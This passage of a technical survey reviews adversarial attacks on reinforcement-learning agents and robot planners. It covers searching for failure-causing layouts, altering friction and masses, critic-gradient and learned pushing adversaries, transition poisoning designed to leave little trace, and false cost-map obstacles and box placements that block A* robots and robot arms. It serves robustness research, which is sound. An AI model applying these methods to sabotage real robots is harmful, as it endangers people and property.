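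In one of their tests, a car must park in a free slot without hitting parked vehicles. Out of 50 random layouts, an average of 0.5 produced a new failure. With DreamTest, the average was 14.5, compared with 11.2 for the best of the older predictors. Even a simple predictor therefore finds far more failures than random selection, and modelling the whole episode brings a smaller further gain. The layout includes the car's starting position and heading as well as the parked vehicles, so obstacles may not cause every failure.

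### Attacking an agent that the attacker cannot run

An attacker who can't run the victim can run the search on a substitute agent. This works only if the failure *transfers*, meaning that the same layout defeats both agents. Ruderman and colleagues found that failures transferred between agents, including those with significantly different architectures. Keeping a network's details secret may therefore offer little protection if an attacker can train another agent on the same task.

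Xu and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how often layouts that defeated earlier versions of an agent also defeat the finished one. They re-ran 4,547 parking layouts from the training record. About 118 of these had originally ended in failure, and 71 of those no longer did, so about 40% still defeated the agent. Fewer than 0.5% of the layouts that the agent had originally handled now defeated it. In a driving task, 62% of the layouts that had originally ended in failure still did, as did about 6% of those that the agent had originally handled.

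A layout that caused an earlier failure is far from certain to cause another, but it is much more likely to do so than a random layout. However, versions of the same agent are unusually similar, so these percentages may be too high for a substitute agent trained by an outsider. Some outcomes may also have differed between runs by chance.

Agents trained in different ways may have fewer weaknesses in common. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that search for objects in simulated homes. The first was trained in generated houses, the second was trained in a different set of indoor scenes, and the third was a general-purpose Gemini model. For each agent, a language model compared 15 successful episodes with 15 failures and proposed measurable causes of failure, such as the share of the route where the target is out of sight. The researchers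 kept only the causes that helped predict failures across a larger set of episodes.

The three agents had different weaknesses. A home arranged to hide the target, for example, might defeat agents that struggle when the target is hard to see but hardly affect those that struggle when the route crosses several rooms. The researchers used their method to build training environments and did not measure how well failures transfer between agents, but their results suggest that the high transfer between Ruderman's agents may depend on similar training. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained could search against several different substitutes and keep only the layouts that defeat all of them.

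Some weaknesses are so common that an attacker could guess them without searching. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) tested robot navigation policies that receive laser distance readings and a few other numbers. Mazes were the hardest environment for every policy, even after training on varied maps. The policy with the most varied training ran out of time in 19.1% of maze runs because it did not commit to a long detour when the direct path was blocked. Adding directions from an A* route planner to a policy's input raised its success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%.

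A dead end on the direct line to the goal is therefore a promising obstacle against a robot that only reacts to its surroundings, but it would probably be much less effective against one with a route planner. Knowing whether the robot has a planner may be more useful to an attacker than knowing its network architecture.

### Testing an agent and attacking it

The same search can serve a developer who wants to fix an agent and an attacker who wants to stop it, though a result that is serious for one purpose can be unimportant for the other. Bhatt and colleagues warn that attackers could use their method to find weaknesses in deployed agents. Kohli and colleagues emphasize that agents must also withstand failures that arise without an adversary.

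A low failure rate on random mazes is weak evidence of security. If one layout in a million defeats an agent, a developer who expects random layouts may reasonably accept the risk, but the layout's rarity doesn't matter to an attacker who can build it. But a search that can change the whole maze can also find failures that no attacker could cause. In a warehouse, for example, the shelves are already in place, and an intruder might be able to move only two or three objects. To simulate such an attack, the search should start from the real map, keep the robot's start and goal fixed, and limit the number of changes.

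Unlike an attacker, who needs only one layout that works reliably, a developer needs a variety of failures, because many similar failures may have a single cause. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extended Indago to prefer layouts that differ from those it has already selected. The extended version found up to 40% more distinct kinds of failure than the original in the parking task, and up to 83% more in a driving task.

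Developers also have the full training record, which outsiders rarely have. DreamTest and Indago both rely on it, but the basic loop does not.

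## Changing forces, friction and transition probabilities

An attacker can change what an agent's actions lead to without moving any walls or objects, for example by oiling the floor, hiding a weight in a robot's body, or shoving the robot at the right moment. Each of these alters the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$.

Suppose the middle square of the three-by-three grid, (2, 2), is a hole that ends the attempt without a reward. The trained agent goes right, right, up, up, and so passes below the hole. The attacker now makes the square (2, 1) slightly slippery:

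$$P\big((3,1)\,|\,(2,1),\text{right}\big) = 0.9, \qquad P\big((2,2)\,|\,(2,1),\text{right}\big) = 0.1$$

The agent makes the same choices as before, but it falls into the hole on one trip in ten, which lowers its expected return from 0.729 to 0.656. Over twenty trips, the chance of at least one fall is 88%. The route up the left side and along the top is just as short and has no slippery square, so the best possible return is still 0.729. The effect of a slippery square, like that of a wall, depends on its position. At (1, 2) it would have no effect, because this agent never goes there.

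### Searching for harmful physics

A physics simulator has no table of transition probabilities to edit. It calculates each next state from parameters such as mass and friction, so an attacker has to search for harmful values of these. Xiao and colleagues look for the dynamics $\mathcal{M}'$ that bring the victim as close as possible to a state the attacker has chosen:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}} \left\lVert\, s'_t - \mathbb{E}\left[\,s_t \mid \pi, \mathcal{M}, s_0\right] \right\rVert$$

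Here $s'_t$ is the chosen state at step $t$, and the expectation is the state that a victim with policy $\pi$ reaches on average from the start $s_0$.

They compared a random search with an attacking program trained by reinforcement learning, and both could change the dynamics by at most 10% of their original magnitude. The victims were a simulated two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a car in the driving simulator TORCS. The attacks were meant to cause a specific failure, such as the Hopper turning over or the car leaving the road and hitting obstacles.

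| Victim | What the attacker changed | Distance to target, random search | Distance to target, learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 32 values for body mass and inertia | 7.91 | 5.76 | 27% |
| Hopper | 20 values for body mass and inertia | 1.89 | 0.0017 | 99.9% |
| TORCS car | 10 values for road friction and bumps | 25.02 | 22.75 | 9% |

The learned search hit the Hopper's target almost exactly, but it was only slightly better than random search against the car. The table doesn't include the distance in the unaltered environment, so it can't show how much either search moved the car towards the target. A large distance also doesn't mean the car drove safely, since it may have crashed somewhere else.

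The target states came from runs under abnormal dynamics, so the victim could reach them under some altered dynamics. An arbitrary target might be much harder to reach. An attacker would also struggle to set 20 masses and inertias on a real robot precisely enough to repeat the Hopper result. Making a robot fall over in any way should require less precision.

### Using the critic to make the situation worse

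Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid the search by reading the victim's critic. Chen and colleagues had used a critic to decide where on a map to put a wall. This attack instead uses it to rearrange the agent's surroundings while the agent is acting, in three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient $\nabla_x V(x)$, which shows how the value estimate changes with each number in the observation $x$.
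2. Take a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest:

$$\eta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x)\rVert}, \qquad x' = x + \eta$$

3. Change the environment from state $s$ to a state $s' = M(s, x')$ in which the agent would really observe approximately $x'$.

Suppose a driving agent observes its gaps to the car in front and the car behind. The critic's estimate rises by 3 for each unit of the front gap and by 4 for each unit of the rear gap, so the gradient has length 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attack shortens the front gap by 0.03 and the rear gap by 0.04, and the estimate falls by about 0.25. A change of the same size in a random direction would be as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

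An observation attack stops after the second step and leaves the other cars where they are. Schott and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an agent driving on a simulated four-lane highway. Moving the other cars and changing their speeds reduced the agent's performance more than falsifying its observations did.

The best network to attack also differed. For moving cars, attacking the critic worked better than attacking the actor, the network that chooses the agent's moves. An attack on the actor searches for situations in which the agent is less sure what to do, but these can be harmless if every available move is safe. For false observations, attacking the actor worked better, because a picture that only looks dangerous may not change the agent's move and leaves the road as safe as before.

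Schott and colleagues also compared their attack with adversaries trained by reinforcement learning to disturb the victim. With small disturbances, the critic-based attack did more damage, because the effect of each disturbance was too faint for the adversaries to learn from. With large disturbances, the adversaries did more damage because they had learned to plan over many steps.

In this work, a state is "valid" if the simulator can represent it, even if it can't be reached under the normal rules. No real attacker could nudge every car on a highway at every moment. The attack also requires knowing which number in the observation belongs to which object, which is simple for a list of distances but not for a camera image. So far, it has mainly been used in training. Agents trained against it in light traffic later did about as well in heavy traffic as agents trained in heavy traffic.

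### An opponent that pushes the robot

The best-known of these learned adversaries comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the disturbance as the move of a second player. At each step, the agent (the "protagonist") sends commands to its motors, and the adversary applies forces to the robot's body. The next state depends on both. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. With $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the protagonist's return at the game's equilibrium is

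$$R^{1*} = \max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; R^{1}(\mu,\nu)$$

Calculating this equilibrium exactly is usually impractical. Pinto and colleagues approximate it by alternately training the protagonist against a fixed adversary and the adversary against a fixed protagonist.

The researchers chose where the forces act, and the adversary learns when and in which direction to push. It pushes the Hopper's foot, both feet of a two-legged walker, or the torso and feet of the HalfCheetah. In another task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. When the cart stood still and the pole was already tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay under it. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down.

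The purpose was to train agents that cope with a world unlike the simulator. Pinto and colleagues reason that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction is a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Agents trained against the adversary did better than ordinary agents when a new adversary attacked them, and when the robot's mass or the ground's friction differed from training.

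When tested without disturbances, the best adversarially trained agent scored 7% higher than the best ordinary agent on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on the walker, but about 1% lower on the Hopper and a swimming robot. The ordinary agents trained without pushes, so these comparisons don't show whether random pushes would have helped as much as those chosen by an adversary.

If the limit on the force is too high, the adversary can always stop the robot, and its success shows no more about the robot than walling off the goal would. Too strong an adversary can also make training less effective. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), driving agents trained with this zero-sum game were neither safe nor efficient, probably because the adversary had become too strong for them to recover from. Rewarding the adversary partly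 for cooperation, and training against an average of its past strategies, gave better results.

### One bad world or a new disturbance at every step

A weight bolted to a robot stays the same for the whole trip, while Pinto's adversary can push differently at every step. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call these the *static* and the *dynamic* model. In the static model, the attacker picks one transition function $T$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{T}$ and keeps it. The best return that an agent can guarantee is then

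$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\; V^{\pi}_{T}(s_0)$$

In the dynamic model, the attacker chooses $T$ at every step. This attacker is at least as strong as one that must keep the same $T$ throughout, because it can make the same choice every time.

Whether an attacker gains by changing the dynamics during an episode depends on which dynamics are permitted. Suppose a robot has to push off at one place and brake at another. On ice, braking fails 20% of the time and pushing off always works. In mud, pushing off fails 20% of the time and braking always works. An attacker who has to choose one surface for the whole floor makes the robot fail on 20% of trips. An attacker who can switch from mud to ice during the trip makes it fail on 36%, since both manoeuvres succeed only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time.

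The attacker gains no advantage from switching if it can set the surface separately for each state and action, because a fixed floor can then have mud in one place and ice in the other. This independence is called *sa-rectangularity*. When it holds and the agent's policy stays the same over time, the two models give the same guaranteed return.

Switching also does no extra harm when one setting is the worst for the agent everywhere. Zouitine and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach its goal through any of three windy corridors. The wind knocks it back with probability $\alpha$ in the first, $\alpha^3$ in the second and $\alpha^6$ in the third, where $\alpha$ is at most 0.5. All three probabilities are highest when $\alpha$ is 0.5, at 50%, 12.5% and 1.6%, so a changing wind can't do more harm than one that stays at this strength.

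Mass and friction usually affect many states at once, so the independence condition fails for most physical changes. An agent that prepares for a different disturbance at every step may then be more cautious than a fixed change requires, and may also prepare for the wrong disturbances. Zouitine and colleagues tested agents under the worst fixed combination of friction, mass and, in some tests, a third parameter. On their scale, ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3, a leading method for robust training, scores 1. Averaged over eleven tests, Pinto's method scored about 0 and random variation of the parameters scored 0.7. Their own method, which repeatedly finds the worst fixed world for the current agent and trains for it, scored 1.88.

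These results are much less favourable to Pinto's method than the original ones, which cover a range of masses and frictions rather than only the worst combination. Training against pushes on the feet may help a robot cope with moderate changes in friction but not extreme ones.

The worst environment parameters also depend on the agent. Zouitine and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand up, repeating the training ten times. The search found the same worst parameter values for the first policy in every run, but after the agent trained for those values, a different combination was worst in six runs. An attacker who tunes a change to one version of a robot may therefore have to search again after an update.

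### Random and chosen disturbances in recent robot tests

Robot developers often vary the physics at random during training, which they call domain randomization. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) uses both static and dynamic randomization. Each simulated environment has its own robot friction, up to 25% above or below normal, and its own object mass, between 0.4 and 1.2 kilograms. These stay fixed, while short pushes of up to 20 newtons hit the object from random directions every second or two. The strongest push is about five times the weight of the lightest object.

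Such variation helps with conditions inside or near the training range, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that it does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. Very wide ranges can also make a robot overcautious and less precise. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), a controller trained with random variation swung up a pole on a cart in all 100 attempts under moderate disturbance and in 88 under severe disturbance.

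Random pushes tend to do less harm than pushes of the same strength chosen by an attacker, partly because random pushes cancel out. If a robot did nothing to correct its course, 100 equal pushes to the left or right at random would typically have the net effect of about ten pushes in one direction. An attacker who always pushed the same way would get the effect of all 100. Real robots correct their course, so the timing of a push also matters.

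Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, built an attack that learns this timing. It falsifies the robot's observations and motor commands and does not apply forces, but the same approach would suit pushes. The attacking program maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \hat{R}(s_t,a_t)\right] - \lambda \sum_{t} b_t$$

where $\hat{R}$ rewards it for making the robot fail, $b_t$ is 1 at steps where it intervenes and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the price of each intervention. The price makes it wait for moments when the robot is vulnerable. Zhang's group argues that an attack at every step wastes most of its effort on moments when the robot is stable.

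Many tests of walking robots use a fixed set of pushes rather than random ones or ones chosen by an attacker. *ADP* (2026) suddenly changes a humanoid's velocity by 1.5 to 4.5 metres per second in each of four directions. Its training method shortened the average recovery time by 47.9% compared with one rival method and by 74.5% compared with another. These are averages over the four directions, whereas an attacker would choose the direction in which the robot recovers worst.

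*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) applies a constant force to the torso of a two-legged robot. A policy trained with a simplified model of the legs fell after 4.77 seconds on average. With an accurate model it lasted 8.48 seconds, and with adversarial training as well, 9.71 seconds. The accurate model added 3.71 seconds, about three times the 1.23 seconds added by adversarial training.

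None of these three walking and balancing tests compares random disturbances with deliberately chosen ones under the same limit. The older comparison by Xiao and colleagues does, and in it the benefit of choosing the disturbances depended heavily on the victim agent.

### Poisoning the transitions during training

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat environment poisoning as a search for the smallest change that makes the attacker's chosen policy the best one to learn. With $\bar{P}$ for the original transitions, $\hat{P}$ for the altered ones and $\pi_\dagger$ for the policy the attacker wants, the problem is

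$$\min_{\hat{P}}\; \lVert \hat{P} - \bar{P} \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger,\hat{P}) \ge \rho(\pi,\hat{P}) + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

Here $\rho$ is the average reward per step. The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the target policy clearly better than the other policies, so that the agent will settle on it. A further condition, $\hat{P}(s'|s,a) \ge \delta\,\bar{P}(s'|s,a)$ with a small positive $\delta$, prevents the attacker from eliminating any transition that was originally possible. The attacker must know the original rewards and transitions but not the agent's learning algorithm.

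The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and is about $10^{30}$ for 100 states and two actions. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the 100 that differ from the target policy in a single state.

A simplified case shows how the attack works. A robot stands at a fork, from which a short corridor leads to the goal in three moves and a long one in five. It can't turn round inside a corridor. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, the short corridor is worth 0.81 and the long one 0.656. The attacker wants the robot to learn to take the long one, and makes the entrance to the short one slippery. With probability $q$, the robot ends up in a state with value $v$ instead of entering. The short corridor is then worth

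$$0.9\,\big[(1-q)\times 0.9 + q\,v\big]$$

and the attacker needs this to be at most $0.656 - \varepsilon$. The smallest $q$ that is enough depends on where the robot slips to:

| The robot slips | Value $v$ | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the fork | 0.656 | 70% | 93% | Impossible |
| Into a hole | 0 | 19% | 25% | 31% |

Sending the robot to a worse state takes a much smaller change. Rakhsha and colleagues use this kind of attack in their proofs, shifting probability towards the state with the lowest value. The "impossible" entry reflects another of their results, that changing the transitions can't always produce the required margin. If the robot only loses one move when it slips, the short corridor still has a value of 0.59 even when a slip is certain, which is too close to 0.656 for a margin of 0.1. In their own test environment,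 a chain of four states, no change to the transitions could produce a margin above 0.85.

Changing the rewards always worked there, though it took increasing effort. It may not work for every kind of task, since *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) distinguishes environments that are vulnerable to reward poisoning from ones that are robust to it. An extended paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), found that changing rewards and transitions together can take the attacker much less effort than changing either alone.

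The extended paper also covers agents that learn during the attack. The attacker then incurs a penalty every time the agent meets an altered transition, so it does best in the long run by altering only the actions the agent is not supposed to take. For example, once the robot has learned to avoid the slippery corridor entrance, it rarely slips, and an observer would see few signs of tampering. A Q-learning agent that keeps trying random actions still meets the altered transitions occasionally, so the attacker's average penalty levels off above zero.

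An attacker can realistically know every transition probability in a small simulated task, but not in most physical ones. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. After a transition, the attacker sometimes replaces the resulting state with one drawn at random from a set. The agent then learns from a mixture of the true transition probabilities and a uniform distribution, and the attacker controls the proportions without knowing the true probabilities. This is an environment attack only if the attacker moves the agent to the new state instead of editing the record of where it went.

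## Obstacles placed against route planners and physical robots

Most of the victims so far have been trained agents, so their failures may come from how they learned. Route planners are a useful comparison because they don't learn a policy in advance. A planner searches the current map for a route and searches again when the map changes. This prevents the simplest failure, pushing forever against a wall that was absent in training. But obstacles can still delay a planner, and some planners fail even when a route is open.

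### A planner on the small grid

A* (pronounced "A-star"), a search algorithm from 1968, is one of the most widely used planners. For each square $n$, it adds the length $g(n)$ of the best route found so far from the start to an estimate $h(n)$ of the distance still to go:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

A* always continues the search from the square with the lowest $f$. If $h$ never overestimates the remaining distance, A* finds a shortest route whenever one exists. On a grid, $h$ can be the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the goal.

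On the three-by-three grid, a wall between (3, 2) and the goal at (3, 3) has very different effects on different navigators:

| Navigator | Moves from start to goal |
|---|---|
| A*, with the wall on its map from the start | 4 |
| A*, finding the wall only on reaching (3, 2) | 6 |
| Trained agent with a fixed policy | Never arrives |

The wall doesn't force a detour, because a four-move route through (2, 3) remains open. A planner that finds the wall late loses two moves because it didn't know about the wall sooner, while only the trained agent fails because of its policy.

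For a navigator that does arrive, the delay splits into two parts. If $d$ is the length of the shortest route before the change, $d'$ the length of the shortest route after it, and $L$ the distance actually travelled, then

$$L - d = (d' - d) + (L - d')$$

The term $d' - d$ is the forced detour, which no navigator can avoid. The term $L - d'$ combines the effects of missing information and bad decisions.

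Missing information alone can make a route much longer. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, study a traveller who finds out that a connection is blocked only on reaching one end of it. Suppose a map has eleven parallel corridors, each ten moves long, and only one of them is open at the far end. Whatever fixed strategy the traveller follows, the open corridor may be the last one it tries. It then travels at least 200 moves, although the best route takes 20. This map has 100 blocked connections. In general, with $k$ blocked connections on a square grid, no deterministic strategy, whether a learned policy or a planner, can guarantee a route less than about $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as the best one.

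Replanning the shortest route after every discovery can do much worse than this limit. In another of the paper's examples, the start and goal are three moves apart, and the traveller finds the direct way blocked. Crossing one row further up always looks two moves shorter than turning back, so the traveller keeps going up and finding the next crossing blocked. With ten blocked connections, it travels 21 moves, while a route on the other side takes five. Chernyshev and colleagues avoid this with a strategy that caps how far the traveller can go in each round and doubles the cap every round, so it doesn't persist in one direction for too long. A replanning robot's delay can therefore come partly from a weak strategy, even if every route it calculates is the shortest on its current map.

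### Delaying an A* robot with one false obstacle

Szvoren and colleagues tried to delay robots that plan with A*, without stopping them. They added the obstacle to the robot's *cost map*, the grid in which its software records where it can and can't drive. A malicious program running inside the robot's software did this, so the attack needed no physical object. The program has to know the map, the robot's position and its goal. It chooses the obstacle's position by brute force:

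1. Run A* to find the robot's planned route.
2. Place an obstacle at one step of this route, run A* again and record the length of the new route.
3. Repeat this for every step of the original route.
4. Add the obstacle that produces the longest new route.

The obstacle must be large enough to force a long detour but must not close off the goal.

Brute force works here because there is only one obstacle. Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018) explain in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges* that an algorithm can find, in almost linear time, the single connection whose removal most lengthens a shortest route. Finding the best set of several connections is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. On a map with 1,000 free squares, there are about 8 trillion ways to place five obstacles.

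Timing matters as much as position. Suppose the direct route is a 20-metre tunnel, and another route from the same starting point is 26 metres long. A false obstacle near the far end of the tunnel has these effects:

| When the obstacle appears | Distance travelled | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot sets off | 26 m | 6 m |
| After 8 m, with the obstacle still ahead | 8 + 8 + 26 = 42 m | 22 m |
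| After the robot has passed the spot | 20 m | 0 m |

The attacking program makes its calculations while the robot is moving, so the obstacle can appear too late. In a simulated warehouse, a small wheeled robot drove from the centre to each of 23 destinations three times while under attack. The average delay was 17.78 seconds, or 36%. The program tended to place obstacles in narrow passages and at corners. The attack failed in six of the 69 runs (8.7%) because the obstacle appeared too late or in a poor position. An attacker who knew the destination in advance could do the calculation before the robot set off and avoid some of these failures.

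The researchers also tested the attack on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in three small layouts:

| Layout | Average delay | Percentage delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% |
| T-wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% |

In the tunnel, the obstacle made the robot take a completely different route. According to the paper's abstract, the delays were even more pronounced on the real robot than in simulation, but the real robot's average delay was slightly lower, at 32%, and most of that came from the tunnel. The layout strongly affects the result, since the same planner was almost unaffected in one layout and took nearly twice as long in another.

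A real object in the same place might delay the robot longer than the false one, since the robot would discover it only when its sensors came within range. But someone would have to carry it there, and Szvoren's group did not test this.

### Blocking a robot arm without consulting its planner

The attack on robot arms by Tang and colleagues aims to block every usable path. It assumes that the attacker knows the arm's dimensions and joints, the shape of the scene and the region the gripper must reach. The attacker doesn't need to know which planner the arm uses and never runs it. The method estimates which parts of the space a path is likely to need and fills them with boxes.

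It first builds a heat map:

1. Sample 15,000 arm postures that don't collide with anything.
2. Give each posture a weight. The weight is higher if the arm can move freely from that posture and has plenty of space around it, because planners tend to favour such postures.
3. Divide the space into two-centimetre cubes, and add the posture's weight to every cube that the arm would fill.

A cube has a high total when many good postures use it. The attacker then places five-centimetre boxes one at a time, each where it covers the most remaining heat. The boxes must lie near the line between the start and the goal region, and at least ten centimetres from both.

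A row of six positions shows how the choice works:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose each box covers two neighbouring positions and the attacker has two boxes. The attacker puts the first box on positions 2 and 3, which have a combined heat of 11. The best remaining place for the second is positions 4 and 5, which adds 5, so the boxes cover 16 of the 21 units of heat. Boxes on positions 1–2 and 3–4 would have covered 17, but finding the best combination takes far longer when there are thousands of positions. Placing one box at a time is proven to cover at least 63% of the best possible total, though strictly the proof applies only without the method's rule that boxes must be a minimum distance apart.

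High coverage doesn't guarantee a blocked path. In the example, position 6 is still open, and a planner might find a way through it. The heat map also counts separate postures, not complete movements, so only tests can show whether the boxes stop the arm. Tang and colleagues compared their method with random placement and with PFA, an older attack that runs a planner repeatedly to improve the positions. Averaged over three scenes and three planners, the planners' success rates were:

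| Boxes | Random positions | PFA | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| 3 | 85% | 72% | 46% |
| 5 | 85% | 53% | 0% |

Choosing positions with the heat map took 1.27 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for PFA. Building the heat map also takes about 20 minutes, but Tang and colleagues say this is necessary only once per robot. That may be too optimistic, since the weights depend on the objects already in the scene, so a new scene would seem to require a new map. On a physical arm, the planner consistently failed with three or five boxes.

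The same boxes also worked against OpenVLA and a similar learned policy, π0.5. With three boxes, OpenVLA never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 14% of the time, while the planners averaged 46%. The paper doesn't specify whether the learned policies faced the same scenes as the planners. If they did, a path often remained and they failed to use it. With five boxes, the planners failed too, so the learned policies may have failed because the task was impossible.

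When the planners fail, they usually report that they found no path, and the arm stays still. The learned policies instead slowed down near a box, drifted into it, and then moved back and forth or got stuck. Touching the box is a mistake even when the task is impossible.

### Planners that fail with a way still open

Some planners don't search a grid but start with a rough trajectory and adjust it repeatedly to make it smoother and keep it clear of obstacles. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* describes the quantity they minimize as

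$$f(x,a) = w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x,a)$$

where $x$ is the trajectory and $a$ the positions of the obstacles. $J_d$ penalizes undesirable motion such as jerks, $J_c$ penalizes closeness to obstacles, and $w_d$ and $w_c$ are weights. An attacker who moves an obstacle changes $a$, and with it the problem that the planner has to solve.

The attacker tries to give this problem a high *condition number*, the ratio between its steepest and shallowest curvature. For example, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 100y^2)$ has a condition number of 100. A method that moves straight downhill must take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction. With a typical step size, each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance in the shallow direction, so the method needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of the way. If both curvatures were equal, one step would be enough. Real planners use faster methods, but they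 have to produce a trajectory in a fraction of a second. The attacker can't calculate the condition number from outside the planner, so it uses sharp changes in the target's direction as a sign that the planner is having difficulty.

In the tests, the obstacle was a second robot that kept repositioning itself near the first. On a crowded map, it reduced the planners' success rates from 84–98% to 10–16% at their default settings. When the second robot moved in a random straight line, the success rate was 90%, so its presence alone doesn't explain the failures. Most failures were collisions with fixed obstacles that were already on the planner's map. Giving more weight to avoiding collisions raised the success rate under attack to about 50%. The first robot had to fly at a constant speed and couldn't stop to wait, which may have made collisions more likely. The results suggest that systems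 that don't use learning can be vulnerable too, and the paper suggests neural networks as one possible remedy.

Even a planner that always finds the shortest route can get stuck. *Pathfinding in stochastic environments* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose shortest route leads through a door. The door closes, so the robot starts on a detour. After three steps the door opens and the robot turns back, but then the door closes again. If this continues, the robot never arrives, even though the detour was open the whole time. The planner fails because it assumes the door will stay as it is. The door in this example opens and closes at random, but a person beside it could do the same on purpose.

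Skrynnik's group then compared planning with learning on maps where obstacles appeared and disappeared at random. The planner, SA*, was a modified version of A*. The learned agent was a neural network with memory, tested on maps it had not seen in training. Each could see only an 11 × 11 area and had 512 moves to reach the goal.

| Random obstacles | A* | SA* | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
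| 25 | 38% | 88% | 93% |
| 50 | 21% | 80% | 90% |
| 100 | 12% | 65% | 74% |
| 200 | 7% | 45% | 45% |

The learned agent handled the added obstacles far better than ordinary A*. Much of the difference arose because ordinary A* kept every blocked square on its map after losing sight of it, so temporary obstacles accumulated until there seemed to be no way through. SA* instead assumes that a previously free square becomes free again once it is out of sight. With 25 obstacles, this change alone raised the success rate from 38% to 88%. The learned agent had trained with up to 46 obstacles. Its lead over SA* was largest, at about ten percentage points, with 50 to 75 obstacles, and had disappeared at 200.

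These results contrast with the experiments in which a single wall defeats a trained agent. Chen and colleagues' path-finders learned one fixed map, while this agent trained on many maps with obstacles that appeared and disappeared. How well a navigator is prepared for a changing map may therefore matter more than whether it learns or plans. But the obstacles were random, so the study can't show which approach would hold up better against an attacker.

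### A humanoid robot, hanging tubes and a safety filter

A robot can also combine a learned policy with a separate check on its movements. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to navigate without a map, using a laser scanner and a depth camera. They then tested it among obstacles unlike those in its training, including ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out and thin tubes hanging at head height. They chose the hanging tubes because they present a very small target to the scanner. The attack consists of the choice of shapes, as no program searched for harmful positions.

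The robot made ten trips among each kind of obstacle with the learned policy alone, and ten more with a safety filter:

| Obstacles | Trips with collisions, policy alone | Trips with collisions, with filter | Average time, policy alone | Average time, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, similar to training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Modified ladders | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
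| Thin hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal on all 60 trips. The collisions are failures of the policy, because with the filter the robot reached the same goals without hitting anything. The numbers are small, and the difference on the ladders, two collisions without the filter and none with it, could easily be chance. The combined results are stronger evidence, because if the filter had no effect, all six collisions would fall on the unfiltered trips only about 1% of the time.

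The filter uses a *control barrier function*, $h(p)$, which is positive where the robot can safely stand, zero at the edge of an obstacle and negative inside it. The edge includes a margin for the robot's own width. At each moment, the filter takes the velocity $v_{\text{des}}$ that the policy wants and finds the closest velocity that meets a safety condition:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_v \lVert v - v_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(p)\cdot v \ge -\alpha\, h(p)$$

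The condition lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a flat wall in metres, and $\alpha$ is 0.75, as in the experiments. If a robot 0.4 metres from the safety margin is commanded to walk straight at the wall at 1 metre per second, the filter limits it to 0.3 metres per second. At 0.2 metres, the limit is 0.15. The filter doesn't restrict movement along the wall. In practice, Compton and colleagues calculate $h$ from a grid of five-centimetre squares, which they fill in from the robot's sensor data and update as it walks.

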